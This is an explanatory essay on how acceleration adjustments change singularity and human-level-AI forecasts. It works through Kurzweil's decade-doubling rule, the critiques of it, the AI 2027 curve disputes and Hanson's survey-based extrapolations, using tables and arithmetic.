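# Adjusting singularity forecasts for accelerating progress, and whether history supports it

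## What an acceleration adjustment is and how it changes a forecast

A technological singularity is a predicted period in which technology, usually through artificial intelligence, changes too fast for people to follow or foresee. Many forecasts of it, or of the human-level AI that most forecasters expect to bring it about, start from a technology's recent rate of improvement and then move the date earlier because the forecaster expects improvement to speed up. An acceleration adjustment is any change to a forecast that makes future progress faster than the observed rate or trend. The size of the adjustment can move the date by decades. Critics call some of these adjustments fudge factors, meaning that the forecaster chose the size by judgement and did not derive it from evidence.

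The term "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function breaks down, usually because its value goes to infinity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) says that in the technological version, the function is the rate of progress. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists nine meanings of the word and finds three main groups: accelerating change, an intelligence explosion (AI systems that improve themselves until they far exceed human intelligence), and a horizon past which people today cannot predict anything. He notes that hardly anyone expects literally infinite progress.

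The adjustment depends on what a forecaster means by "singularity". If the word means accelerating change, the speed-up is itself the prediction. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, used it for the arrival of creativity and intellect beyond those of present-day humans, which could happen even if progress were perfectly steady. Sandberg describes such a model, in which machine intelligence rises in a straight line from a very low start and people notice little until it passes quickly through the narrow human range.

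### Forty years of work at a changing rate

Suppose a researcher has spent 20 years in an area of AI and thinks it has covered a third of the distance to human-level performance in that time. At that rate, the whole distance takes 60 years, so 40 remain. This method, constant-rate extrapolation, divides the remaining distance by the recent rate of progress. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (2020), where HLAI means human-level AI, applies it to researchers' own estimates but warns that the resulting times may be too long if progress is accelerating and continues to do so.

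Now let the rate double every D years. Measure work in years at today's rate, so that the rate starts at 1 and stands at 2^(t/D) after t years. Adding up the rate from now to year T gives the work done by then:

work done by year T = (D/ln 2)(2^(T/D) − 1)

Setting the left side to 40 and solving for T gives T = D × log₂(1 + 40 ln 2/D), where ln 2 is about 0.693. T is about 25 years if D is 20, and about 19 years if D is 10, the pace that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claims for technology as a whole. The table also covers other rates and a goal ten times as far away.

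| What the rate of progress does | Years to finish 40 years of work | Years to finish 400 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 40 | 400 |
| Doubles every 20 years | 25 | 78 |
| Doubles every 10 years | 19 | 48 |
| Doubles every 5 years | 14 | 29 |
| Halves every 30 years | 112 | never |
| Halves every 20 years | never | never |

The adjustment shortens long forecasts proportionally more than short ones. If the rate of progress doubles every ten years, a 40-year forecast falls by roughly half, but a 400-year forecast falls to about an eighth. Misjudging the amount of work left also changes the date less, because when the rate doubles every D years, twice as much work never adds more than D years. Someone who thinks 40 years of work remain when 400 do is wrong by 360 years at a constant rate, but by only about 29 if D is 10. So once a forecaster accepts a short D, it is more useful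 to argue about D than about how much work is left.

Doubling the rate of progress every 20 years brings the goal 15 years sooner than a constant rate would, but halving it every 20 years means the goal is never reached. With that halving, the total work done approaches a limit of 20/ln 2, or about 29 years' worth at the initial rate, which is less than the goal requires. If the rate halves every 30 years instead, the limit rises to about 43 years' worth, which is just enough, and the goal arrives after 112 years.

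The researcher above took the starting rate from a 20-year average, which understates the current rate if progress was already accelerating. If the rate had been doubling every 20 years all along, the next 20 years would bring twice as much progress as the last 20. That would cover the remaining two-thirds, so the goal would be 20 years away instead of 25. Applying the doubling only from today onward assumes that acceleration begins now. A forecaster can also make the opposite error by taking the starting rate from a recent burst of progress and then adding further acceleration because of that same burst. This counts one piece of evidence twice, and if the burst was temporary, both the starting rate and the added acceleration will be wrong.

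### Linear, exponential and superexponential growth

Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor every year, so its doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double, stays constant. In superexponential growth, the doubling time shrinks.

An exponential forecast can look like a bet on acceleration, because every year's gain is larger than the last. But if a quantity has doubled every two years for three decades, a forecaster who lets it double every two years for one decade more has only extended what people already observed. There is no acceleration adjustment in that. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), a forecast revision by the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, treats steady exponential growth as a reasonable default for many measures of AI. The adjustment enters when someone shortens the doubling time. (In the 40-year example a doubling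 rate did count as one, since the forecast it changed assumed a constant rate.)

Shortening the doubling time soon has a large effect. A quantity that doubles every year takes ten years to double ten times, roughly a thousandfold increase. If the first doubling takes a year and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before, ten doublings take about six and a half years. Infinitely many doublings take only ten years, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … adds up to 10. The curve reaches infinity at that date, called a finite-time singularity, and its equation gives no meaningful value afterward. AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, drew on a curve of this kind. titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* works out the curve's formula and objects, among other things, that "superexponential" does not specify a particular curve. Infinitely many curves grow faster than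 an exponential, so a forecaster has to justify the one chosen.

Sandberg uses a growth law from economics, X′ = gX^φ, where X is the level of knowledge, X′ its growth per year, g a constant, and φ a measure of how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. Growth is linear if φ is 0 and exponential if φ is 1. If φ is even slightly above 1, X becomes infinite in finite time. The curve whose doublings each take 10% less time than the last follows this law with φ at about 1.15, which looks fairly close to 1.

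Some superexponential curves never reach infinity, though. Sandberg gives two growth equations that differ only in whether a logarithm is squared. If X grows at the rate (1 + log X)X, the solution is exp(e^t − 1), which keeps accelerating but is finite at every date. If X grows at the rate (1 + (log X)²)X, the solution is exp(tan t), which becomes infinite at t ≈ 1.57. If both start at 1 when t = 0, the curve that stays finite is higher at t = 1, at about 5.6 against 4.7. Nobody with noisy data up to that point could say with much confidence which curve the data followed.

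Sandberg doesn't think an infinity discredits a model. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also contain infinities, and physicists read them as marking where the theory stops applying. That seems right, but it means the equation is least trustworthy on the last, nearly vertical stretch of the curve, and so are the dates it gives for milestones there.

### Acceleration depends on the unit

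A claim that progress is accelerating is incomplete without a scale, because the same series can accelerate on one scale and rise steadily on another. The series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 accelerates in raw units, with gains of 1, 2, 4 and 8, but rises steadily on a logarithmic scale because it doubles at each step.

Subtracting a constant, like taking logarithms, can change whether a trend counts as superexponential. Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a kind of work. If a team's coding uplift goes from 1.1 to 1.2, 1.4 and 1.8 over equal periods, it grows by 9%, then 17%, then 29%, which is superexponential. Subtracting 1 from each figure leaves only the gain over unassisted work, and the resulting series of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 is exponential. The AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, now prefers to extrapolate the subtracted figure, in part because its members expect that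 trend to be closer to an exponential, which would make the forecast depend less on how much acceleration they assume.

The same forecasters expect two measures of the same AI systems to grow differently. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* plots both against the logarithm of effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. The forecasters expect the index to follow a straight line and the time horizon to grow faster than exponentially, because the time horizon compares AI with people. A system that could finish every task people can finish would have an infinite time horizon but only finite ability.

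Whether science as a whole has accelerated also depends on which findings one counts. Sandberg cites Rescher's law, under which the number of first-rate findings grows with the logarithm of investment. If investment grows exponentially, the number of first-rate findings grows only linearly, while the number of second-rate findings may grow as fast as investment.

This is a problem for the researcher who has covered a third of the distance, because that could mean a third of the problems, of the score on some test, or of the effort. The rate of progress can be constant by one of these measures while changing by the others.

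### Where the size of an adjustment comes from

Forecasters choose the size of an acceleration adjustment by fitting a curve to past acceleration, arguing from concepts, modelling a feedback loop, or using judgement.

Fitting can rest on very little data, though it looks like the most empirical approach. Gerald Hawkins proposed an equation for the dates of "mindsteps", fundamental changes in how humans think. Each gap is a quarter as long as the one before, so the dates converge on about 2053. Sandberg points out that Hawkins had only five data points. He also objects to lists of historic turning points in general, because people remember recent events better and find them more dramatic, which by itself makes the gaps appear to shrink. It is easy to pick events selectively, consciously or not, and people who already believe in a singularity are more likely to try curves that contain one.

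A conceptual argument tends to indicate whether progress will speed up, but not by how much. For example, AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* argues that an AI system should need fewer new skills to go from one-year tasks to 100,000-year tasks than from one-second tasks to one-day tasks, because people handle very long projects with general skills such as planning and breaking work into parts. Even if that is true, it doesn't establish whether each doubling should take 2% less time or 20% less. Conceptual arguments can also count against acceleration. The economists Hakenes and Irmen ruled out growth laws with φ above 1 because infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. Sandberg reasonably answers that such a law may describe growth well for a while and stop applying before growth becomes infinite.

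Models of a feedback loop derive the size of the adjustment from the strength of the loop. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, assumed that once machines approach human ability they join the computer science community, that a larger community shortens the doubling time of computing power per dollar, and that cheaper computing adds more machines to the community. With computing power per dollar at first doubling every four years, Sandberg gets a finite-time singularity in under five years if the rate of spending on AI is 1 in the model's units, in about 11 years if it is 0.1, and in 21 to 22 years if it is 0.01. A hundredfold cut in spending therefore multiplies the wait by less than five. The forecast depends almost entirely on the loop, so it is only as good as the assumption that a larger community speeds up hardware in proportion. The waits are also counted from the point when machines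 are already near human level.

That leaves judgement, which also affects the other three. For AI 2027, the forecasters asked subject experts and people with good forecasting records to estimate the inputs, including how fast time horizons double. titotal called the 10% cut per doubling seemingly arbitrary, and the forecasters concede that they still set the shape of their curve partly by intuition. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, go further and argue that beliefs about the long-run path of technology are not technical findings. On their account, people who expect stagnation, steady growth or a singularity disagree about whether innovations will outpace bottlenecks, and expertise in present-day AI does not settle that. This may be too pessimistic for forecasts a few years out, where forecasters can at least test a curve against data.

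An adjustment is more than a fudge factor if the forecaster states the unit in which progress is supposed to accelerate, gives a source for both the size and the direction of the adjustment, and tests the result on data not used to set it. The forecaster can wait for new data or run a backcast, which runs the model backward and compares it with the historical record. The AI 2027 forecasters admit that they had not backcast their time-horizon curve before publishing it. Constant-rate extrapolation should meet the same conditions, because it also assumes a specific acceleration, which is zero.

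The same applies to an adjustment for slowing down. Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of Kurzweil, fitted an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, to the spread of the internet in the early 2000s, and expected use to settle at around 72%. Fisher and Severini put use in the United States at about 92% and still rising. Modis had presented the 72% figure as notional. His adjustment had a unit and a source for its size, but the forecast failed on the later data.

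## Kurzweil's rule that the rate of progress doubles every decade

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known adjustment for accelerating progress. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that most long-range forecasts are far too cautious because forecasters assume the recent pace of change will continue. He calls this the "intuitive linear" view, and his own, in which the pace itself keeps rising, the "historical exponential" view. He thinks even experts slip into the linear view, because a short piece of an exponential curve looks straight and people remember the last few years much better than the slower years before them.

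Kurzweil explains the rising pace by his law of accelerating returns, under which each stage of an evolutionary process supplies the tools for the next. *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* gives the example of computers. Engineers designed the first ones on paper, and now computers work out many details of their successors. As a process becomes more productive, it also attracts more money, which speeds it up further. Kurzweil counts both biology and technology as evolutionary processes, so he puts the first cells, the human species and the World Wide Web in one accelerating series.

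Kurzweil accepts that any single technology runs into limits and follows an S-curve. But as one method (he calls it a paradigm) nears its limit, investment moves to a replacement, which starts a new S-curve. In the 1950s, for example, engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until the tubes could no longer hold a vacuum, and by then transistors already had a market in portable radios. Overall growth stays exponential as long as each new S-curve begins in time.

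Theodore Modis, the critic whose forecast of internet use failed, accepts the chain of S-curves but doubts that it goes on forever. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he argues that the small curves add up to a larger S-curve, which also levels off. In his model, product generations get longer until the larger curve is half complete and then get shorter. A worker who sees products replaced three times as often as before could infer that the underlying technology is about 87% exhausted. So Modis can read the same shrinking intervals as a sign that growth is nearing its end. But this doesn't fit the long history Kurzweil describes very well, because the intervals there shrink from the start, while Modis's model requires them to lengthen first.

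Kurzweil's rule is that the rate of paradigm shifts, which he equates with the overall rate of technical progress, doubles about every ten years. He adds that the acceleration is itself accelerating, so ten years is only the current doubling time.

### How 100 years becomes 25

A Nobel laureate once told Kurzweil on a panel that self-replicating nanomachines were 100 years away. Kurzweil agreed that they needed about 100 years of progress at the current rate, but thought that much progress would take less time. He made the same point in an interview with the Academy of Achievement: "a hundred years at today's rate of progress, which will take 25 years." He also says that the 21st century will bring 20,000 years of progress at today's rate.

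A simple calculation reproduces both figures, though Kurzweil may have reached them another way. It assumes that progress throughout each decade runs at the rate reached by the decade's end. The first decade then runs at twice today's rate and yields 20 years of progress, and the second runs at four times today's rate and yields 40. The next five years, at eight times today's rate, yield another 40, which makes 100 years of progress in 25. Ten full decades yield 20 + 40 + 80 + … + 10,240, or 20,460 years of progress.

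Kurzweil's calculation overcounts because it applies the doubled rate to the whole decade, when the rate only reaches that level at the decade's end. If the rate rises smoothly, the formula in the previous section gives about 30 years instead of 25 for 100 years of progress at the initial rate, and about 15,000 years of progress instead of 20,000 for the whole century.

| Claim | Kurzweil's figure | Each decade at its final rate | Smoothly rising rate |
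|---|---|---|---|
| Time to make 100 years of progress | 25 years | 25 years | 30 years |
| Progress in the next 90 years | 10,000 years | 10,220 years | 7,370 years |
| Progress in the next 100 years | 20,000 years | 20,460 years | 14,760 years |
| Progress in the 20th century, at the rate of 2000 | 20 or 25 years | 20 years | 14 years |
| Time to make 20 years of progress, then 20 more | 14 years, then 7 | 10 years, then 5 | 12.5 years, then 6.6 |

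The 90-year figure comes from the Long Now Foundation's *Escape velocity*, a summary of a talk Kurzweil gave in 2005. It also fits the cruder method. The pair in the last row, from his article *Reinventing humanity*, is closer to the smooth calculation. He may have rounded differently on different occasions.

The results depend much more on the ten-year doubling time than on the method. If the rate rises smoothly but doubles every 20 years, 100 years of progress takes about 43 years. A century then brings about 900 years of progress, less than a sixteenth of the 15,000 it brings when the rate doubles every ten years.

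In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess criticizes a stronger rule than the one Kurzweil proposed. Kurzweil gave 14 years and then 7 years for two successive blocks of 20 years' progress, and Bess assumes that the times keep halving. He calculates that after about 27 years, all the technological change of the 20th century would fit into eight hours, and calls this absurd. That series would produce a finite-time singularity, which a fixed ten-year doubling doesn't do. Under Kurzweil's rule, the third block takes about 4.5 years, the fourth about 3.4, and the fifteenth still takes about 11 months. Kurzweil writes that growth rates stay finite and only look infinite to people today.

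The nanomachine example also gives an approximate date for testing the rule. A century of progress in 25 years, counted from 2001, ends in 2026. Nobody has built the kind of machine the panel debated. That counts somewhat against Kurzweil, but the smooth calculation gives a date of about 2031, and the laureate's 100 years was a guess. If the machine needed 400 years of progress at the 2001 rate, the rule would give a date near 2049.

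### The evidence for ten years

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, supports the claim that progress is accelerating with a chart of milestones that runs from the formation of the galaxy to the present. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line. Modis had collected most of the data for his own papers, from lists by the astronomer Carl Sagan, the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer and others.

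A straight line on such a chart means that the doubling time shrinks as the endpoint approaches, rather than staying fixed at ten years or any other length. Modis condensed the lists into 28 milestones, and in his set the gap after each milestone is on average about half the time that then remained until 2000. If that pattern is exact, the rate of milestones doubles whenever the remaining time halves. A doubling takes 50 years when a century remains and ten years when 20 years remain, and the rate becomes infinite at the endpoint. The chart can therefore give almost any doubling time, depending on the date chosen.

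The line on Kurzweil's chart stopped about 30 years before the book appeared. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), the blogger Kevin Drum extended it to the month before he wrote and reported that paradigm-busting inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by email that nobody can validly extend a log-log plot, because its time axis cannot go into the future. He wrote that the chart shows only that progress accelerated in the past, and that the trend to extend is in another chart, which shows how quickly people adopted the telephone, television and later inventions.

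That answers Drum, but it also means that Kurzweil's ten-year doubling time can't come from the milestone chart. People who fit a curve to the milestones tend to find more extreme acceleration than Kurzweil's rule implies. In *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, Korotayev (2025) reanalysed Kurzweil's series and reports that a simple curve with a singularity around 2027 fits a separate list by Alexander Panov almost perfectly. On such a curve, the doubling time would have been ten years in 2007, five in 2017 and a few months by late 2026.

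The milestones also may not show acceleration at all. Modis, who assembled them, wonders whether the crowding of recent events "is simply a matter of perception". Like Sandberg, he notes that people remember recent events better, and he thinks this could explain the whole pattern. Someone told him he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the internet, and he asks whether people a thousand years from now will have heard of either.

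The other complaint is that whoever compiles a list can choose events that fit. Kurzweil answers that he combined 15 lists, made by different people for different purposes, and that they all show the same trend. This is a fair reply to the charge that one person picked convenient events, but it doesn't remove any bias that all the compilers share, and they all lived in the 20th century or later. Modis also says that only 12 of the 15 lists were independent. One reached him without dates, so he supplied them, and another consisted of his own guesses. One source was a biology professor's assignment for a class. Only Sagan's list covered the whole period with dates.

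Counting inventions in other ways can reverse the result. The physicist Jonathan Huebner found that the rate of innovation peaked in 1873 or 1916, depending on the measure, according to Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*. The article finds Huebner about as implausible as Kurzweil.

Modis also fitted two curves to the milestones and checked them against later events. On one, the change per milestone keeps growing exponentially, and on the other it peaks and then declines. The exponential curve put the next milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, with one every six days by 2022, while the slowing curve put the next one in 2033. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis reports that none of the milestones due by 2018 appeared, and he takes this as support for the slowing curve. Their absence is good evidence against the exponential curve but weaker evidence for the slowing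 one, whose first predicted milestone isn't due until 2033. Someone who counts large language models as a milestone would also dispute that none has appeared.

The decade rule needs a separate test because it predicts much less acceleration than the curve that failed. In Modis's set, the last interval runs from about 1950 (DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy) to about 1995 (the internet and the sequencing of the human genome). If the rate of milestones doubled every decade during that interval and has kept doubling since, about eight more of similar size should have arrived by 2026. It's hard to count eight without treating smartphones and social networks as being as important as the transistor.

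Kurzweil's other evidence doesn't show that the rate of progress doubles every ten years either. The telephone took about 50 years to reach a quarter of Americans, and the cell phone took about seven. Adoption time therefore halved fewer than three times in roughly a century, or once every 35 to 40 years. Kurzweil also says that the 19th century brought more technological change than the nine centuries before it, and that the first 20 years of the 20th century brought more than the whole 19th. These comparisons are too loose to establish a ten-year doubling, because both would also be true if the rate doubled steadily every 20 years.

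The 2001 essay does contain a mathematical model, but it is a model of computing. Let V be computing power per dollar, W the knowledge of how to build computers, and N the amount spent on computation. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W and that W grows in proportion to N × V. With constant spending, knowledge grows exponentially. With exponentially growing spending, the growth rate itself grows exponentially, and he calls this double exponential growth. (The formula he prints for this case has time squared in the exponent, which grows more slowly than a double exponential, but his assumptions do lead to the result he describes.)

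He then fits a double exponential to computing data from the 20th century. In the fitted formula, the growth rate rises 3.4-fold per century, so it doubles about once every 57 years. The absolute yearly increase in computing power per dollar doubles about once a year. Neither doubling time is ten years, and the model has no variable for the rate of paradigm shifts. Kurzweil says he has models behind the ten-year figure, but it can't come from this one, and as it stands the figure is much closer to a fudge factor than to a measurement.

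### What the rule implies about the past

In Princeton CITP's *How Much Progress?*, computer scientist Ed Felten tested the 20,000-year claim by applying it to the past. He calculated that it implies 7% more progress each year than the year before, so the rate doubles every decade. If that doubling time is fixed, each decade brings as much progress as all earlier time combined. People would therefore have made as much progress between 1992 and 2002 as between 1,000,000 BC and 1992, which he thought could not be right on any reasonable definition of progress.

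The objection largely stands even if doublings took far longer in the distant past, as Kurzweil's position allows. Suppose the rate doubled every ten years during the 20th century and only every thousand years before that. At the rate of progress in the year 2000, everything before 1900 would then amount to about 1.4 years of progress and the 20th century to about 14, including about 7 from the 1990s. The 1990s would therefore contain nearly half of all technological progress made up to 2000.

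Whether that is absurd depends on how progress is measured. For computing power per dollar it would be an understatement, since a quantity that doubles every year gains far more in a decade than in all the time before. Felten's objection is very strong for progress as he meant it, which was advances in knowledge, understanding or well-being. Kurzweil applies his rule to technology as a whole, so he needs a measure by which the 1990s count for more than electrification, antibiotics and powered flight, and counting paradigm shifts doesn't obviously provide one.

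The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made a similar argument in *Singular Simplicity* (2008) by comparing his life with that of his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aircraft, nuclear power, computers, most vaccines and all antibiotics, while child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80%. Nordmann, born in 1956, thinks he has seen less change, mainly the growth of information technology, plus the contraceptive pill. In his view, the Moon landings led to little, and biotechnology and nanotechnology had not yet affected his life.

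Nordmann also chose his examples by hand, and a reader responded by listing dozens of changes since 1957, from pocket calculators and MRI scanners to satellite navigation. But if the grandmother lived from 1885 to 1965, the decade rule implies that Nordmann saw about 19 times as much progress between 1956 and 2008 as she did in her whole life. Even a badly biased comparison could be evidence against a difference that large.

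Nordmann also objects that even real acceleration would not justify extending the trend into the future. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, held partly because the semiconductor industry adopted it as a plan and spent heavily to meet it. Other fields have no such plan. He mentions brain-computer interfaces, which went from 2 bits per minute in 2002 to 40 in 2006. Enthusiasts therefore expected them to match speech by 2020, but ignored how hard users had to concentrate to send each bit. Kurzweil's general reply to arguments about limits is his chain of S-curves, together with a claim that the resources for innovation are close to unlimited this century. That reply addresses physical limits in computing, but not Nordmann's point that a trend in one field may be little guide to progress in another.

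Economists looked for the effect in productivity, meaning output per hour of work. In a discussion at Econlib (2005), a reader quoted an essay by the economist Arnold Kling that turns the rule into a forecast. If productivity grew 3.5% a year in the decade to 2005, it should grow 7% a year in the decade to 2015 and 14% in the decade to 2025. Actual American productivity growth was far below both forecasts. Another commenter, Barkley Rosser, objected to using productivity as the test. He argued that if research has diminishing returns, innovations can multiply without a matching rise in productivity growth, and he thought this had been roughly true of patents for decades. This defence doesn't help Kurzweil much, because he predicted in 2001 that the economy's underlying growth rate would double about every decade.

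Kurzweil's defence is that official statistics miss improvements in quality. He cites an estimate by the economists Mark Bils and Pete Klenow that the quality of existing goods rose by 1.5% a year over two decades, while the official method allowed for only 0.5%. The problem is real, but correcting it adds about one percentage point a year. For a forecast of 14% to be right, the statistics would have to be missing more than ten points a year, and the error would have to have grown very quickly since 2001.

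### Why the 2029 date is a separate forecast

Kurzweil is now better known for his forecast of human-level AI than for the decade rule. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he has said many times that AI will match human beings at every task by 2029. He bases that date mainly on computing power, plus an argument that software will follow, and makes almost no use of the decade rule.

Kurzweil based his hardware argument on an estimate that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second (100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections per neuron × 200 calculations per second per connection). In 2001 he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2023. He noted that an error of a factor of 100 in the brain estimate would move the date by only about six years.

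This forecast also includes an adjustment for acceleration, but it is small. His fitted formula predicts that computing will reach the brain's capacity around 2024. If computing had kept growing at the formula's rate for 2000, it would have reached it around 2028. The adjustment therefore brings the date forward by about four years, whereas the decade rule takes 75 years off a century.

Software is the weaker half of the argument, and Kurzweil agrees that hardware alone is not enough. He expected researchers to scan the brain in ever finer detail and copy its design. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, objected in 2011 that each advance in understanding a system as complicated as the brain tends to make the next one harder, an effect he called the complexity brake. Kurzweil has answered similar arguments by saying that the genome contains the brain's design and compresses to about 50 million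 bytes, which he considers manageable. But a small set of instructions can produce something that takes a very long time to understand, so the size of the genome doesn't settle how fast neuroscience will advance. Kurzweil thinks the relevant understanding is growing exponentially. AI Impacts identifies this as a key disagreement and suggests that resolving it would require better measures of progress in neuroscience.

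In 2010 most specialists would probably have sided with Allen. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010) cites neuroscientists and AI researchers who called Kurzweil's timeline highly unrealistic because people had almost no idea how to reverse engineer a brain. They were right about the brain, but AI developers have since made enormous progress without copying one. In late 2026, his predicted date looks early but no longer eccentric, and serious forecasters disagree about whether human-level AI will take a few years or several decades. Kurzweil has kept to his date, and Penguin promotes his later book with the claim that AI will exceed human intelligence by the end of this decade.

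How well Kurzweil's prediction holds up depends a lot on which version people judge. He has a $20,000 bet with the software pioneer Mitchell Kapor that an AI will pass as human by 2029. Chatbots already pass as human in short written conversations. Doing everything that any human can do is much harder, particularly if it includes physical work. Kurzweil also tends to score his own predictions generously. He rated 89 of his 108 predictions for 2009 as entirely correct and another 13 as essentially correct, meaning that they would come true within a few years.

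Whether human-level AI arrives by 2029, as Kurzweil predicted, will be weak evidence about the decade rule. It could arrive on time because computing became cheap and companies spent heavily on AI, while medicine, transport and energy improved no faster than before. It could also arrive late because the software was harder than Kurzweil thought, even if technology in general had kept accelerating. To make 2029 a test of the rule, he would have needed to estimate in 2001 how many years of progress, at that year's rate, human-level AI required. That estimate could then be compared with the roughly 86 years of progress the rule implies by 2029 if the rate rises smoothly. His argument for the date doesn't include this estimate and relies instead on a count of calculations per second.

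## Hanson's forecast without acceleration, and what surveyed researchers reported

In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), the economist Robin Hanson estimated how long human-level AI would take at the then-current rate of progress. Unlike Kurzweil, he did not adjust for acceleration.

Hanson asks people with about 20 years in a subfield of AI what fraction of the distance to human ability the subfield has covered in that time, then extrapolates at a constant rate. Hanson, an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, guessed 5–10% for the probability-related areas he knew best. At 5%, the whole distance takes 400 years, of which 380 remain, while at 10% only 180 years remain. He concluded more loosely that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates, and maybe a great many centuries.

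Hanson left out acceleration because he hadn't noticed any. Progress looked steady to him over 20 years, and over 30 years it had arguably slowed, since Judea Pearl's 1988 book on probabilistic reasoning was such a big advance. A few other veterans at the same conference roughly agreed. His assumption was therefore based on the observations of a handful of people in one branch of AI.

Over the next five years he asked other researchers he met the same question. Wendy Hall answered less than 1% for computer-assisted training, and Claire Cardie answered 20% for natural language processing. Boi Faltings thought that programs for constraint satisfaction (finding solutions that meet a set of conditions) had passed human ability before the 20 years began. Hanson asked about each field as people had conceived it 20 years earlier, so that nobody could redefine it to fit whatever had since gone well.

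### Why one survey gives 372 years and another gives 36

AI Impacts applied the same method to about 15 of Hanson's informal answers and to its own 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. From the survey it used 107 of 111 answers, leaving out those from people who thought their area had already reached human level.

| Who answered | Number of answers | Median years to human level, from 2020 |
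|---|---|---|
| Hanson's contacts | about 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |
| 2016 survey, 20 years or more in the field | 8 | 142 |
| 2016 survey, 10 years or more | 38 | 86 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years | 69 | 24 |

The 372 years follows from an answer of 5% given in 2012. If 20 years of work covered 5% of the distance, the whole distance would take 400 years. Subtracting those 20 years and the eight from 2012 to 2020 leaves 372.

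Experience explains some of the gap between the surveys, but the choice of fields may matter more. Hanson's contacts included people in analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, which nobody in the 2016 survey named as their area.

AI Impacts suggests that veterans may give longer forecasts because most of the progress was recent, so their average includes slow early years that newcomers missed. But the acceleration would have to be extreme to explain the whole difference. Suppose one person has spent 25 years in a field and another five. Even if the field made all its progress in the last five years, the veteran's forecast would be only five times as long as the newcomer's. Counted from 2016, when people answered, the median forecasts were 146 years for veterans and 28 for newcomers, a ratio of slightly more than five. With only eight veterans, that ratio is very uncertain, but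 some of the difference probably has another cause. AI Impacts also mentions that newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen.

Experienced researchers don't seem to be more pessimistic in general. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked researchers directly in 2023 when human-level AI would arrive, and their answers didn't differ significantly with time in the field.

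Most researchers in the larger surveys reported acceleration. In 2016, 67% thought their area had moved faster in the second half of their time in it than in the first. The share was 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023. In each year, no more than 18% thought the first half was faster. Of the nine people who answered Hanson on this point, four saw acceleration, three saw no change and two saw a slowdown.

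An older AI Impacts page, *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, says in its summary that only one of Hanson's respondents observed acceleration, "in the slowest moving subfield", but the table on the same page lists four. The summary's description matches Aaron Dollar, who put progress in robotic grasping at less than 1% in 2014 and was the only respondent who had reported acceleration by then. David Kelley reported it in July 2015, and Henry Kautz and Jeff Legault did in 2016. AI Impacts most likely wrote the summary before Kelley answered and never updated it.

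The timing of those four answers is more informative than their number. Nobody reported acceleration to Hanson before 2014, and Kelley, Kautz and Legault all placed it in the two to five years before they answered, when deep learning was spreading through AI. Hanson may well have been right about the 20 years he judged in 2012, but his answer may have gone out of date soon afterward.

### How much acceleration changes Hanson's figure

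If the rate of progress doubles every ten years, the conversion formula given earlier turns 372 years into about 47, so the forecast date moves from 2392 to 2067. The table applies the same formula to a range of survey answers, counting years from the date of each answer.

| Distance covered in 20 years | Years left at a constant rate | Rate doubles every 20 years | Rate doubles every 10 years | Rate doubles every 5 years |
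|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,980 | 122 | 71 | 41 |
| 5% | 380 | 76 | 48 | 29 |
| 10% | 180 | 57 | 38 | 23 |
| 20% | 80 | 38 | 27 | 18 |

At a constant rate of progress, changing the survey answer from 5% to 10% shortens the forecast by 200 years. Keeping the answer at 5% but letting the rate double every ten years shortens it by 332 years. The same doubling reduces the gap between the forecasts based on the two surveys from 336 years to about 29.

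The assumed acceleration therefore affects the forecast more than the surveyed fraction does, but Hanson's question measures acceleration much less precisely. People gave a percentage for the distance covered, but mostly reported only whether they had noticed any acceleration. If the rate of progress doubles every 20 years, the second half of a 20-year career brings about 41% more progress than the first. A researcher could easily miss that, or attribute it to a few unusually good years. "No noticeable acceleration" is therefore compatible with a doubling rate that would cut Hanson's forecast from 380 years to 76.

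Critics of the method also point out that progress was steady while its inputs grew rapidly. The computing power available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold in the 20 years Hanson asked about. Extending that growth for 372 years gives a factor of about 10⁵⁶, far more than physics is likely to allow. This could mean that the percentages were misleading and the last stretch will go much faster than the first, or that progress will slow down once computing stops growing so quickly. The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust the 372-year forecast, but it gives less support to any particular shorter one.

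### How the forecasts have fared

Cardie estimated 20% progress in 20 years, or 1% a year. At that rate, natural language processing would be about a third of the way to human ability by 2026. Kautz's 2016 estimate for language was only 10%, which would have grown to about 15% by now. Both figures seem far too low given current language models. The robotics estimates are harder to fault, since Legault's 5% in 2016 would have grown to about 7.5%, and robots are still far worse than people at general physical work.

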